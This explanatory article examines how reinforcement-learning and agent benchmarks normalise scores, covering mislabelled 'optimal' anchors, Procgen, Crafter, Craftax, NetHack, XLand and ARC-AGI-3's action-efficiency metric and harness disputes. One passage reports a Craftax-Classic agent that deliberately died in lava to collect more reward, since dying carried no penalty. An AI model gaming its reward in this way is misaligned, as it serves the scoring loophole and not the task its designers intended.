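The students provide a rough substitute, since they also started without the rules. In GemForge, the best student scored 790 of the 791 possible points within five episodes, so a newcomer can come very close to the solver's optimum. In Catnip, the best student and the best agent both stay below 75% of the reference, even after ten episodes. The results don't show whether the rules are too hard to learn in that time or the estimated reference is higher than anyone can score.

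For a benchmark with hidden rules, it makes sense to report both the optimum and the scores of several human players. The optimum shows how many points are available, and the human scores show how many of those points newcomers earned.

### "Optimal" scores that are something else

Some recent papers call a reference score "optimal" even though agents passed it long ago. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) trains simulated robots with many versions of the reward at once. It rescales each score between random play and the return of "an optimal policy as defined in previous works". The scores it treats as optimal include 3,942 for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 10,574 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that earns points by running fast.

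These two numbers are the scores of TD3, the 2018 learning algorithm that the *ANO* paper uses as its "expert". *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *RN-D* (2026) both list the same scores for all five locomotion robots under the heading "TD3". The random scores also match, to three decimal places.

Other algorithms have beaten TD3 by a wide margin. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of the papers whose procedure Nauman and colleagues follow, another algorithm averages 8,509 in Ant and 17,433 in HalfCheetah. On the scale of Nauman and colleagues, those are 2.14 and 1.63 times "optimal". The same paper gives TD3's average in Ant as 3,942, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,912 to 4,972, but the true optimum of a game would not depend on how a few training runs turned out.

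The anchor for HalfCheetah varies considerably between papers. Here is how an agent that scores 13,000 points would look with five of them.

| Upper anchor | What it is | Normalised score of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,574 | TD3 | 1.22 |
| 12,135 | An "expert" agent in the D4RL benchmark | 1.07 |
| 13,528 | TD3 with larger networks | 0.96 |
| 14,824 | SAC, another standard algorithm, with larger networks | 0.88 |
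| 17,433 | The higher average from the 2025 comparison | 0.75 |

The D4RL figure appears as a "reference max score" in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the two figures for larger networks come from *ProDVI* (2026). The papers use slightly different versions of the task, so the comparison is approximate, but the same agent scores 22% above one anchor and 25% below another. None of the five anchors is a proven maximum.

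Nauman and colleagues take 14 tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The "optimal" scores for these tasks are round numbers such as 700 and 800. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes such numbers as success scores, although its column heading is also "Optimal Score". A success score is a pass mark that an agent may well exceed. Of the 23 tasks in the 2026 paper's main comparison, only the four from the DeepMind Control Suite have a true upper limit.

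The label does not undermine the 2026 paper's main result, that the new method improved on its baseline by about 10%, because both were scored with the same anchors. But a reader who takes 1 to mean perfect play will badly underestimate how much improvement is still possible in the running tasks. An optimality gap on this scale would have the same problem, because for Ant and HalfCheetah it would measure how far a score falls below TD3's.

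The 2025 paper has the same kind of mislabelling for Atari. Nauman and colleagues use a single normalisation formula whose upper anchor is called "Optimal Returns", but for Atari they set it to the usual human scores. They aim to keep results between 0 and 1, but their agent that learns 26 games together gets a normalised score of 3.75 in Boxing. Its return in that game is 45.1, less than half of the 100 points that a perfect player would score.

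Their average of 0.849 for that agent is an ordinary mean human-normalised score, not 85% of optimal play, as it would be under the formula. Four games in which the agent beat the human tester (Krull, Boxing, Crazy Climber and Road Runner) supply 64% of the total. With scores capped at 1, the average would be 0.46, and it would still be relative to a tester with two hours of practice.

The *ANO* paper avoids the problem, since Zhang and colleagues call their TD3 anchor an expert score and state which papers supplied the numbers.

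## When every episode brings a new level

Each level has its own best possible score. If a program builds a new maze for each episode, some mazes contain more treasure than others, so 50 points may be the maximum in one and a poor result in the next. Researchers rarely have reference scores for every level a generator can produce, so they usually give each game one lower and one upper reference score, both averaged over many levels, and compare the agent's average with them.

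### Training levels and test levels

Procgen is a set of 16 generated games. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of each game and testing on new levels from the same generator. They recommend 200 training levels for an easier setting that needs about an eighth of the computing power. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and on new levels.

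Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an Atari game. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

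A Procgen score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training set. Cobbe and colleagues also describe a second protocol, in which the agent trains and tests on the full range of levels. This protocol measures how fast an agent learns, and its scores are not comparable with those of agents trained on 500 levels.

### Procgen's minimum and maximum

Cobbe and colleagues obtained the lower anchor by training an agent that could not see the screen, and the upper anchor in three different ways.

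| Game | Hard: min | Hard: max | Easy: min | Easy: max | Source of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Rules of the game |
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Rules of the game |
| BigFish | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 | Rules of the game |
| Climber | 1 | 12.6 | 2 | 12.6 | Average maximum over many generated levels |
| StarPilot | 1.5 | 35 | 2.5 | 64 | PPO after 8 billion steps |

In Maze, the only reward is 10 points for finding a piece of cheese, so the blind agent's average score of 4 means it found the cheese in about 40% of the hard mazes. An agent that finds it in 70% of them averages 7 points, which gives a min-max normalised score of (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5.

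In Climber, the player earns points for each star and a bonus for collecting them all, so the maximum score varies from level to level. A perfect player's normalised score would be above 1 on levels with many stars, below 1 on levels with few, and about 1 on average over many levels.

The maximum used to normalise StarPilot scores comes from an agent that trained for 40 times the usual number of steps. Cobbe and colleagues judged its play very close to optimal, but a better agent could still score above 1. The normalised score also depends on the difficulty setting, so 35 points in StarPilot is 1 on the hard scale and 0.53 on the easy one.

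Even a maximum score calculated from a game's rules may be slightly too high, because some levels may be unsolvable. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable, but do not guarantee it. If 1% of the hard mazes had no route to the cheese, a perfect player would average 9.9 points, which gives a normalised score of 0.98.

### Dividing by PPO's score

Many later Procgen papers divided each agent's score by PPO's. Agarwal and colleagues found that these *PPO-normalised scores* have a heavy tail, so a few games with very high ratios largely determine the mean.

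An invented example with the easy constants shows how this happens. Suppose PPO scores 4 in BigFish and a new method scores 12, while in CoinRun PPO scores 8 and the new method 9. The PPO-normalised scores are 3 and 1.125, so BigFish dominates the average, even though the new method gains about 0.2 in both games on the min-max scale. The BigFish ratio is large mainly because PPO scored so low there.

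Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend min-max scores, which have no such tail and also suit methods that do not build on PPO. On that scale, the optimality gap is 1 minus the mean.

They also checked published claims that one Procgen method beats another, using ten runs per game for each of six methods. For each claim, they calculated the probability of improvement, their head-to-head measure. Several claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely. For UCB-DrAC and PLR, the probability was 40% to 50%, so the method with the claimed improvement was, if anything, slightly more likely to lose.

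An improvement can still be real when the probability of improvement is near 60%. A method that always wins in three games and ties in the other 13 has a probability of improvement of 59%, however large its three wins are. The 40% to 50% result is harder to reconcile with a real improvement.

### Two levels and two averages

Suppose random play scores 0 on two levels of the same game. A human scores 10 on the first level and 100 on the second, and an agent scores 5 and 90.

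| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Agent | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Agent / human | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The *ratio of totals* is 95 / 110 = 0.86. The *mean of per-level ratios* is (0.50 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70. Both are correct, but the ratio of totals weights each level by the human's score, so level 2 counts ten times as much as level 1. If random play scored above 0, the researcher would first subtract its score on each level from both players' scores.

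The ratio of totals suits a game in which a point is worth the same on every level, such as one point per rescued passenger. The ratio is then the number of passengers the agent rescues for each one the human rescues. Researchers score Procgen in a similar way, averaging an agent's return over levels before they normalise it.

The mean of ratios is better when each level is a separate test and the generator sets the number of available points arbitrarily. In a puzzle game where levels offer more points just because they are larger, the agent's poor result on level 1 should count as much as its good result on level 2.

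However, the mean of ratios is badly distorted when the human's score on a level is close to that of random play. Adding a third level on which the human scores 1 and the agent 6 raises the mean of ratios from 0.70 to 2.47, but the ratio of totals only to 0.91.

Luck in the human's scores also raises the mean of ratios. Suppose the agent always scores 10, and the human scores 5 or 15 with equal chance. They are equally good on average, but the ratio is 2 half the time and 0.67 the other half, which averages 1.33. Having several people play each level reduces this error. Dividing by a solver's optimum, as Learn2Play Bench does in most of its games, removes it, because the optimum does not depend on how anyone played.

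### The same seeds for everyone

Both averages depend on the human and the agent playing the same levels. They might instead each play ten levels drawn at random from the two types in the example. If the human gets seven high-scoring levels and the agent three, the human averages 73 points and the agent 30.5, a ratio of 0.42. If the agent gets seven and the human three, the human averages 37 and the agent 64.5, a ratio of 1.74. The agent's skill is the same in both cases. If they play the same seeds, this source of error disappears.

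For example, *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every trained model on the same 1,024 worlds of Craftax, a survival game with generated worlds, ten times each. For the three main models, the standard error of each model's average score was about 0.19 points, while the standard deviation across the three averages was 0.57. Differences between training runs were therefore the larger source of uncertainty, and more test worlds would have helped little.

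A seed does not always determine everything that happens. In Procgen, the game responds deterministically to each action once the level exists. In the Craftax tests, each world started the same way every time, but later random events differed. None of the six models that Zhu and colleagues trained with their full method defeated the gnome warrior, a type of enemy, in all ten attempts at any world.

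The seeds must also be new to both the agent and the human player. An agent that trained on a test level, or a person who has already played it, may remember where things are. When nobody can replay the original human levels, the best substitute is a large sample of levels from the same version of the game. Zhu and colleagues found that identical agents scored 0.23 to 0.29 points higher on a newer version of Craftax.

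### Crafter and its 22 achievements

In open-ended worlds, a researcher may know the highest possible score without knowing how often any player could reach it. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world where the player has to find food and water, fight off monsters and make tools. An agent earns 1 point the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. It also loses or gains 0.1 for each point of health lost or regained. The highest return is about 22.

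Hafner gave agents 1 million steps and calculated each achievement's *success rate*, the percentage of all training episodes in which the agent unlocked it. Five human experts played 100 episodes in total, after reading the instructions and practising for up to several hours. The table compares their success rates with those of random play and DreamerV2, the best agent Hafner tested.

| Achievement | Human experts | DreamerV2 | Random play |
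|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 100% | 92.7% | 24.4% |
| Place table | 100% | 85.7% | 4.4% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 100% | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Collect stone | 100% | 42.7% | 0.0% |
| Collect drink | 92% | 80.0% | 9.3% |
| Place stone | 90% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Eat cow | 89% | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| Collect coal | 86% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Defeat zombie | 84% | 53.1% | 0.1% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
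| Make stone sword | 78% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Wake up | 73% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Collect sapling | 67% | 86.6% | 50.2% |
| Collect iron | 53% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Make wood sword | 45% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Place furnace | 32% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Defeat skeleton | 31% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Place plant | 24% | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Make iron sword | 22% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect diamond | 12% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
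| Eat plant | 8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Human-normalising each row would not work, because random play beats the experts at waking up and at placing plants, which makes the human margin negative for those two achievements. DreamerV2 places plants far more often than either random play or the experts, but its human-normalised score for it would be −193%.

Hafner instead combines the 22 success rates with a geometric mean. If s(i) is the success rate for achievement i in per cent, from 0 to 100, the Crafter score is

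S = exp( (1/22) × sum of ln(1 + s(i)) ) − 1.

Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps a single success rate of zero from making the score zero. The formula rewards unlocking many different achievements, so an agent that always unlocks 11 achievements and never the other 11 has an average success rate of 50% but a Crafter score of only 9%. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% increases the score plus 1 by 3.2%, while raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% increases it by 0.2%.

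The choice between score and return changes how close an agent seems to human performance. The experts had a Crafter score of 50.5% and an average return of 14.3. DreamerV2 had 10.0% and 9.0, and random play had 1.6% and 2.1. DreamerV2 closed 57% of the gap between random play and the experts in return but 17% in score. Some of the difference arises because Hafner measured return over the last 100,000 steps and the score over all of training. Most of it probably comes from the iron tools and diamonds, which DreamerV2 never obtained.

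Human level on Crafter is also far below the maximum. The experts unlocked all 22 achievements in only 5 of their 100 episodes.

Hafner's agents are now out of date. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) presented EMERALD, the first agent to pass the human experts within 10 million steps, with a score of 58.1%. EMERALD had ten times Hafner's original budget, so its score does not show that an agent can pass the experts in 1 million steps.

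With far more practice, an agent can do much better than the experts and still fall short of the maximum. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. After 10 billion steps, it unlocked almost every achievement in each episode, but it collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes, compared with 12% for the human experts.

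The reward caused part of the remaining shortfall. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Losing health to hunger or thirst reduces the reward, but dying in lava does not, so an agent with few achievements left to unlock can get more reward by ending the episode. When Naderi and colleagues trained it with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped doing this, and its success rates for collecting diamonds and eating a plant, the two hardest achievements, rose significantly.

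### Craftax: a fifth of the maximum

Zhu and colleagues report that the full version of Craftax adds floors below the surface and has 67 achievements. Each is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, for a total of 226 points.

| Method | Training steps | Return | Share of 226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 billion | 41.9 | 18.5% |
| Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum | 2 billion | 46.7 | 20.7% |
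| DiCode, with a large language model | 2 billion | 48.6 | 21.5% |
| PPO | 4 billion | 46.6 | 20.6% |

The Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum uses fixed rules to choose what the agent practises, while in DiCode a language model writes the practice levels. The DiCode figure and the result after 4 billion steps come from other researchers, who used different software versions and time limits, so small gaps between rows mean little. Zhu and colleagues trained their PPO agents for 2 billion steps and tested them on the same worlds as their own method, so the 4.8-point gain is the most reliable comparison here.

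The nine hardest achievements are worth 72 points, nearly a third of the maximum, and none of these PPO or Anchor-and-Harvest agents unlocked any of them. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) describes Craftax as challenging even for expert human players and reports that trained algorithms had reached only its first four levels. A score of 20.7% therefore shows what share of the maximum points an agent collects, but not whether a good human player would collect more.

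Agents with similar average returns can also have very different skills. Zhu and colleagues compared two sets of agents that practised on levels from the same language model, with extra rules restricting which tasks one set could practise. The average return was 43.9 without the rules and 44.0 with them. But agents without the rules defeated a gnome warrior in 15.1% of episodes, against 1.6% for agents with them, and ate a bat in 14.1%, against 0.5%.

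### NetHack

In NetHack, a 1987 computer game, the player crosses a generated dungeon full of monsters and traps to fetch an amulet from the bottom (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). It is hard for people too, because players need to know so much about its many items. Researchers measure progress by the game's own score, the deepest dungeon level reached or a *progression* percentage, and the same play can look quite different depending on the measure.

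*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested GPT-5 without any practice. When it could call ready-made skills, it averaged 1,279 points and 4.64% progression over 32 episodes. When it had to choose every basic action itself, it averaged 233 points and 1.78%. Its score was thus 5.5 times as high with the skills, and its progression 2.6 times as high. By either measure, it was far from finishing the game.

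Newer models score higher and can improve with experience. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) kept each model's parameters fixed but let it revise its notes, tools and strategies after every ten games, for 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 2,000 points in the first three rounds of testing and about 6,000 in the last five. Claude Opus 5 rose only from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420.

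All the models played the same ten unseen games in each round, but each round used new games, so a run of easy dungeons could have raised the later scores. That is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's threefold gain, from 2,000 to 6,000 points, because the other models improved little or not at all on the same dungeons. Still, the gain does not show how Claude Opus 5.5 compares with a human player.

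Results also vary widely between runs. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which tests a way for agents to keep a log of their play, therefore recommends reporting the best of several runs where possible. This makes agents look better the more runs they get. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the best of N runs is in effect the result of a different method, one that runs N times and keeps the best result, and that researchers should repeat that whole procedure to measure it fairly.

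### XLand: an estimate of the best score

DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional world that generates the games as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to see an opponent who is trying to hide. An episode lasts two minutes, and the agent earns a point for every step at which it meets its goal.

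The best attainable score differs greatly between tasks. If the goal is to hold a sphere, a player who starts beside it can do so almost from the beginning, but a player who has to search for it loses time, however skilled. Raw scores therefore need rescaling here too.

Nobody knows the best score for each goal, so Stooke and colleagues estimate it from the agents they have trained so far:

normalised score = agent's performance on the goal / best known performance on the goal.

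An agent's performance is its average return over many landscapes, in the least favourable combination of other players and their goals. The best known performance comes from the best mixture of trained agents, in which each agent plays a certain share of the time. In game theory, this is the value of a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Stooke and colleagues average over landscapes before dividing the agent's performance by the best known one, so the score for each goal is a ratio of totals, but each goal then counts equally.

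An average of normalised scores over goals can hide complete failures, so "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" reports an agent's score at every percentile from 0 (its worst goal) to 50 (its median). One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more. An agent that excels at 40% of goals and scores nothing on the rest has a score of zero at every reported percentile.

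This system rewards agents for fixing their failures, but it often cannot rank two agents because each is ahead at some percentiles. An agent's normalised score can also fall when its play hasn't changed. If an agent earns 40 points on a goal where the best known performance is 50, its normalised score is 0.8. Once a new agent earns 80, the old agent's score drops to 0.5. Scores from different stages of training are therefore comparable only if researchers recalculate them with the same estimates of the best performance. A score of 1 means only that an agent has matched the best one trained so far, and a person might still do much better.

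## Counting actions against a human baseline: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games launched in March 2026, has a human reference for every level, whereas XLand compares agents only with other agents. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish a level compared with how many a person took, not on points.

### 135 games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine reasoning, set up its own game studio for ARC-AGI-3. Designers made each level by hand instead of generating them from seeds, and the games are deterministic.

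The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. A language model gets a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

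Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers want random play to beat a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, but they allow a higher rate in tutorials. In the game ls20, random play beats the tutorial once in 355 attempts.

The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps two hidden sets of 55 each. It uses the *semi-private* set to test commercial models. These run on their developers' servers, so the games could leak. Only the foundation's annual competition uses the *fully private* set.

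ARC Prize's own documents contradict each other on which games are harder. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy, in a copy from November 2026, describes them as harder than the semi-private set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which fit the ARC-AGI-3 paper's description better. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because anyone can tune an agent to games they have seen. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human games.

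### From an action count to a percentage

ARC Prize calls its score *relative human action efficiency* (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). An action is any move that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. Random play almost never gets past the tutorial, and the formula doesn't subtract a lower reference score.

The calculation has six steps:

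1. For every level the agent finishes, divide the human baseline h, the number of actions a person needed, by the agent's own number a.
2. Cap this ratio at 1.15, so that one clever shortcut cannot dominate the game's score.
3. Square the result.
4. Average the squared values over the game's levels, using each level's number as its weight. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and an unfinished level counts as 0.
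5. Cap the game's score at the weighted share of levels finished.
6. Average over all games.

In symbols, the score for a finished level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

and the score for a game with n levels, of which the agent finished the first k, is the smaller of

If S(1) to S(n) are the scores on a game's n levels, and each level is weighted by its number, the game's score is (1 × S(1) + 2 × S(2) + … + n × S(n)) / (1 + 2 + … + n). An agent that scores 1 on the first k levels and 0 on the rest therefore gets (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

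If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The invented game below has five levels, like the paper's examples.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
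| 5 | 50 | unfinished | – | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 1.92 + 0.36 = 3.78, and dividing by 15 gives a game score of 25%. The agent finished four of the five levels, which capped its score at 10/15, or 66.7%. The cap matters only for agents that beat the human baseline, because otherwise the weighted average cannot exceed it.

RHAE is thus a weighted mean of per-level ratios, not a ratio of totals. The designers chose this because levels differ greatly in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about ten times as many actions as level 1, so an agent's performance at the start would barely affect a ratio of totals.

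### A limit of five times the human count

The 1% score in the example with 100 actions cannot occur in an official test. A full test of one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. With a baseline of 10, the agent has 50 actions, so if it finishes the level, its ratio is at least 1/5 and its level score is at least 4%.

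The limit could greatly lower the score of an agent that is slow to discover the rules but then plays well, because an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the limit makes a negligible difference because a slower finish would have earned almost nothing, but this is true only for the level the agent fails to finish. Suppose an agent needs six times the human count on level 2 of a five-level game and would match the human baseline on the other four. It would score 87% without the limit, but with the limit it scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

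### Is the cap before or after the square?

In the paper's formula, the cap of 1.15 applies to the ratio, and squaring comes afterwards. The highest possible level score is then 1.15² = 1.3225, or 132%. But the paper's prose gives the range of a level score as 0% to 115%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation also states that an agent can receive at most 1.15 for a level, which implies that the cap applies after squaring:

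S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

The prose description is probably right, since it matches the documentation and the foundation's announcement of the cap. If so, an agent reaches the maximum score with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, rather than the 13% fewer that the printed formula requires.

The two versions give different scores only when an agent beats the human baseline on some levels, because the extra credit can offset weaker levels. If an agent gets the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on the last, it scores 85% if the cap applies after squaring and 96.5% if it applies before. The choice of version made no practical difference while every model scored below 1%, but the best models now beat the baseline on nearly every level.

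### The testers

The foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants got no explanation of the games and had one attempt at each. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had a hard limit of 30. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

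In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, about three times as many as the benchmark kept. Games that baffled the testers went back to the designers or were dropped. This selection deliberately favours people over agents, because the foundation wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) reached the end, although the foundation describes these games as 100% solvable by humans. All ten testers finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. In sp80, the median tester completed two of six levels, which limits that person's score to 3/21, or 14%. A human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore combines results from the people who completed each level, much like the "top human" in Learn2Play Bench.

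Some testers may have given up early. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and a tester who was stuck could earn more by moving on to an easier game. The foundation excluded sessions in which people raced through the games with little effort.

The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. ARC Prize ranks them from fewest actions to most and takes the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. This *upper median* is the third-place count among either four or five people. Few people complete the late levels, so the baseline there is usually more demanding than the typical tester's performance. Two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their action counts.

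The foundation also estimates the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows the rules, but it does not score agents against that figure. This avoids the problem with Learn2Play Bench's exact optima, which include points that no newcomer could have earned. Agents and testers both have to use actions to learn how a game works.

### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline was the second-best tester's action count on each level, and no level score could exceed 100%. The foundation changed both rules in April 2026, after people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games.

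In at least one level, an unlucky early choice, made without enough information, could put the lowest action count out of reach. Because the baseline was the second-best tester's action count, one such choice could ruin a score. The 100% cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after beating it by a wide margin on every other level.

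ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The effect can be much larger on a single level, because the score grows with the square of the baseline. If the second-best tester took 10 actions and the median tester 15, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% against the second-best tester and 56% against the median.

The foundation describes the new baseline as typical proficient play. That seems fair for early levels, which nearly everyone completes, but towards the end of a hard game the baseline reflects proficient players more than typical ones.

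### Twice the actions, a quarter of the score

The designers based RHAE on *success weighted by path length*, a measure of how directly a robot reaches its destination, and added the square. Without the square, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the designers thought was too high to distinguish near-human play from clearly inefficient play. They also wanted to discourage blind search. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the two best agents scored 12.58% and 6.71% by trying as many different actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

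Squaring also rewards uneven performance. On two levels with equal weight, an agent with ratios of 1 and 0.2 scores 52%, while an agent with 0.6 on both scores 36%, although both have an average ratio of 0.6. With the harmonic means that Lim and colleagues use for Atari, the even agent would score higher.

Another drawback is that a low score can conceal a lot of finished levels. An agent that finishes every level of every game in five times the human number of actions scores 4%. An agent that matches people on the tutorial of every six-level game and gets no further scores 1/21, or 4.8%. The second agent scores slightly higher, although the first has worked out every game in the benchmark. The foundation replies that per-level scores show where an agent is weak, and it publishes replays of official runs, but these don't help a reader who sees only the headline percentage.

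*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. For such models, RHAE mostly measures how many levels they finish. The benchmark's designers had expected an AI to need many more actions than a person, even in games it could solve.

### 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one

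The most contentious question is what supporting software, or harness, a model may use. At launch, the official test gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Each reply carried over to the next turn, so a model could leave itself notes. The designers argued that a truly general system would not need outside help with a new task, and that a score from a specialised harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

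Researchers built harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and the ARC Prize Foundation then tested them on the whole public set. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

The tr87 result is good evidence that the model could read the grid and operate the controls, so neither held it back. The harness carried over to tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers worked with, but not to bp35, which 12 of the 14 human testers also failed. The foundation nevertheless concluded that success with a harness does not carry over to unseen games, and The Decoder, a news site, described the 97.1% on tr87 as a score on a known game.

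Later results make the foundation's conclusion look too strong. In its 2026 competition, agents had to play hidden games without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tested guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. None of these techniques was specific to one game.

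On the public games, harnesses had come close to the maximum by July. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This method scored 98.98% with two Claude models. They used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80% and kept the better score, which raised the result somewhat.

### What a model may remember

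OpenAI objected to the official set-up for a different reason. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it argued that the test made GPT-5.6 Sol forget too much. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

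OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns and had the model compress old history instead of losing it. These changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output text, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The model finished all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level 1.

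According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish two scores, one for each of two setups. The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The *Provider Adapter* lets the model use its developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compressing history.

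The choice of harness strongly affected the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is fair in that it treats all providers alike. The Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human testers, since people don't forget their reasoning after each move. Other harnesses let a model write and run code, using tools the human testers didn't have. ARC Prize therefore treats results from those harnesses as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

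### Scores in late 2026

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Eight months later, several models were near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports some scores separately for each harness. The table combines these two sources with ARC Prize's earlier results. All scores are for the semi-private games.

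| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

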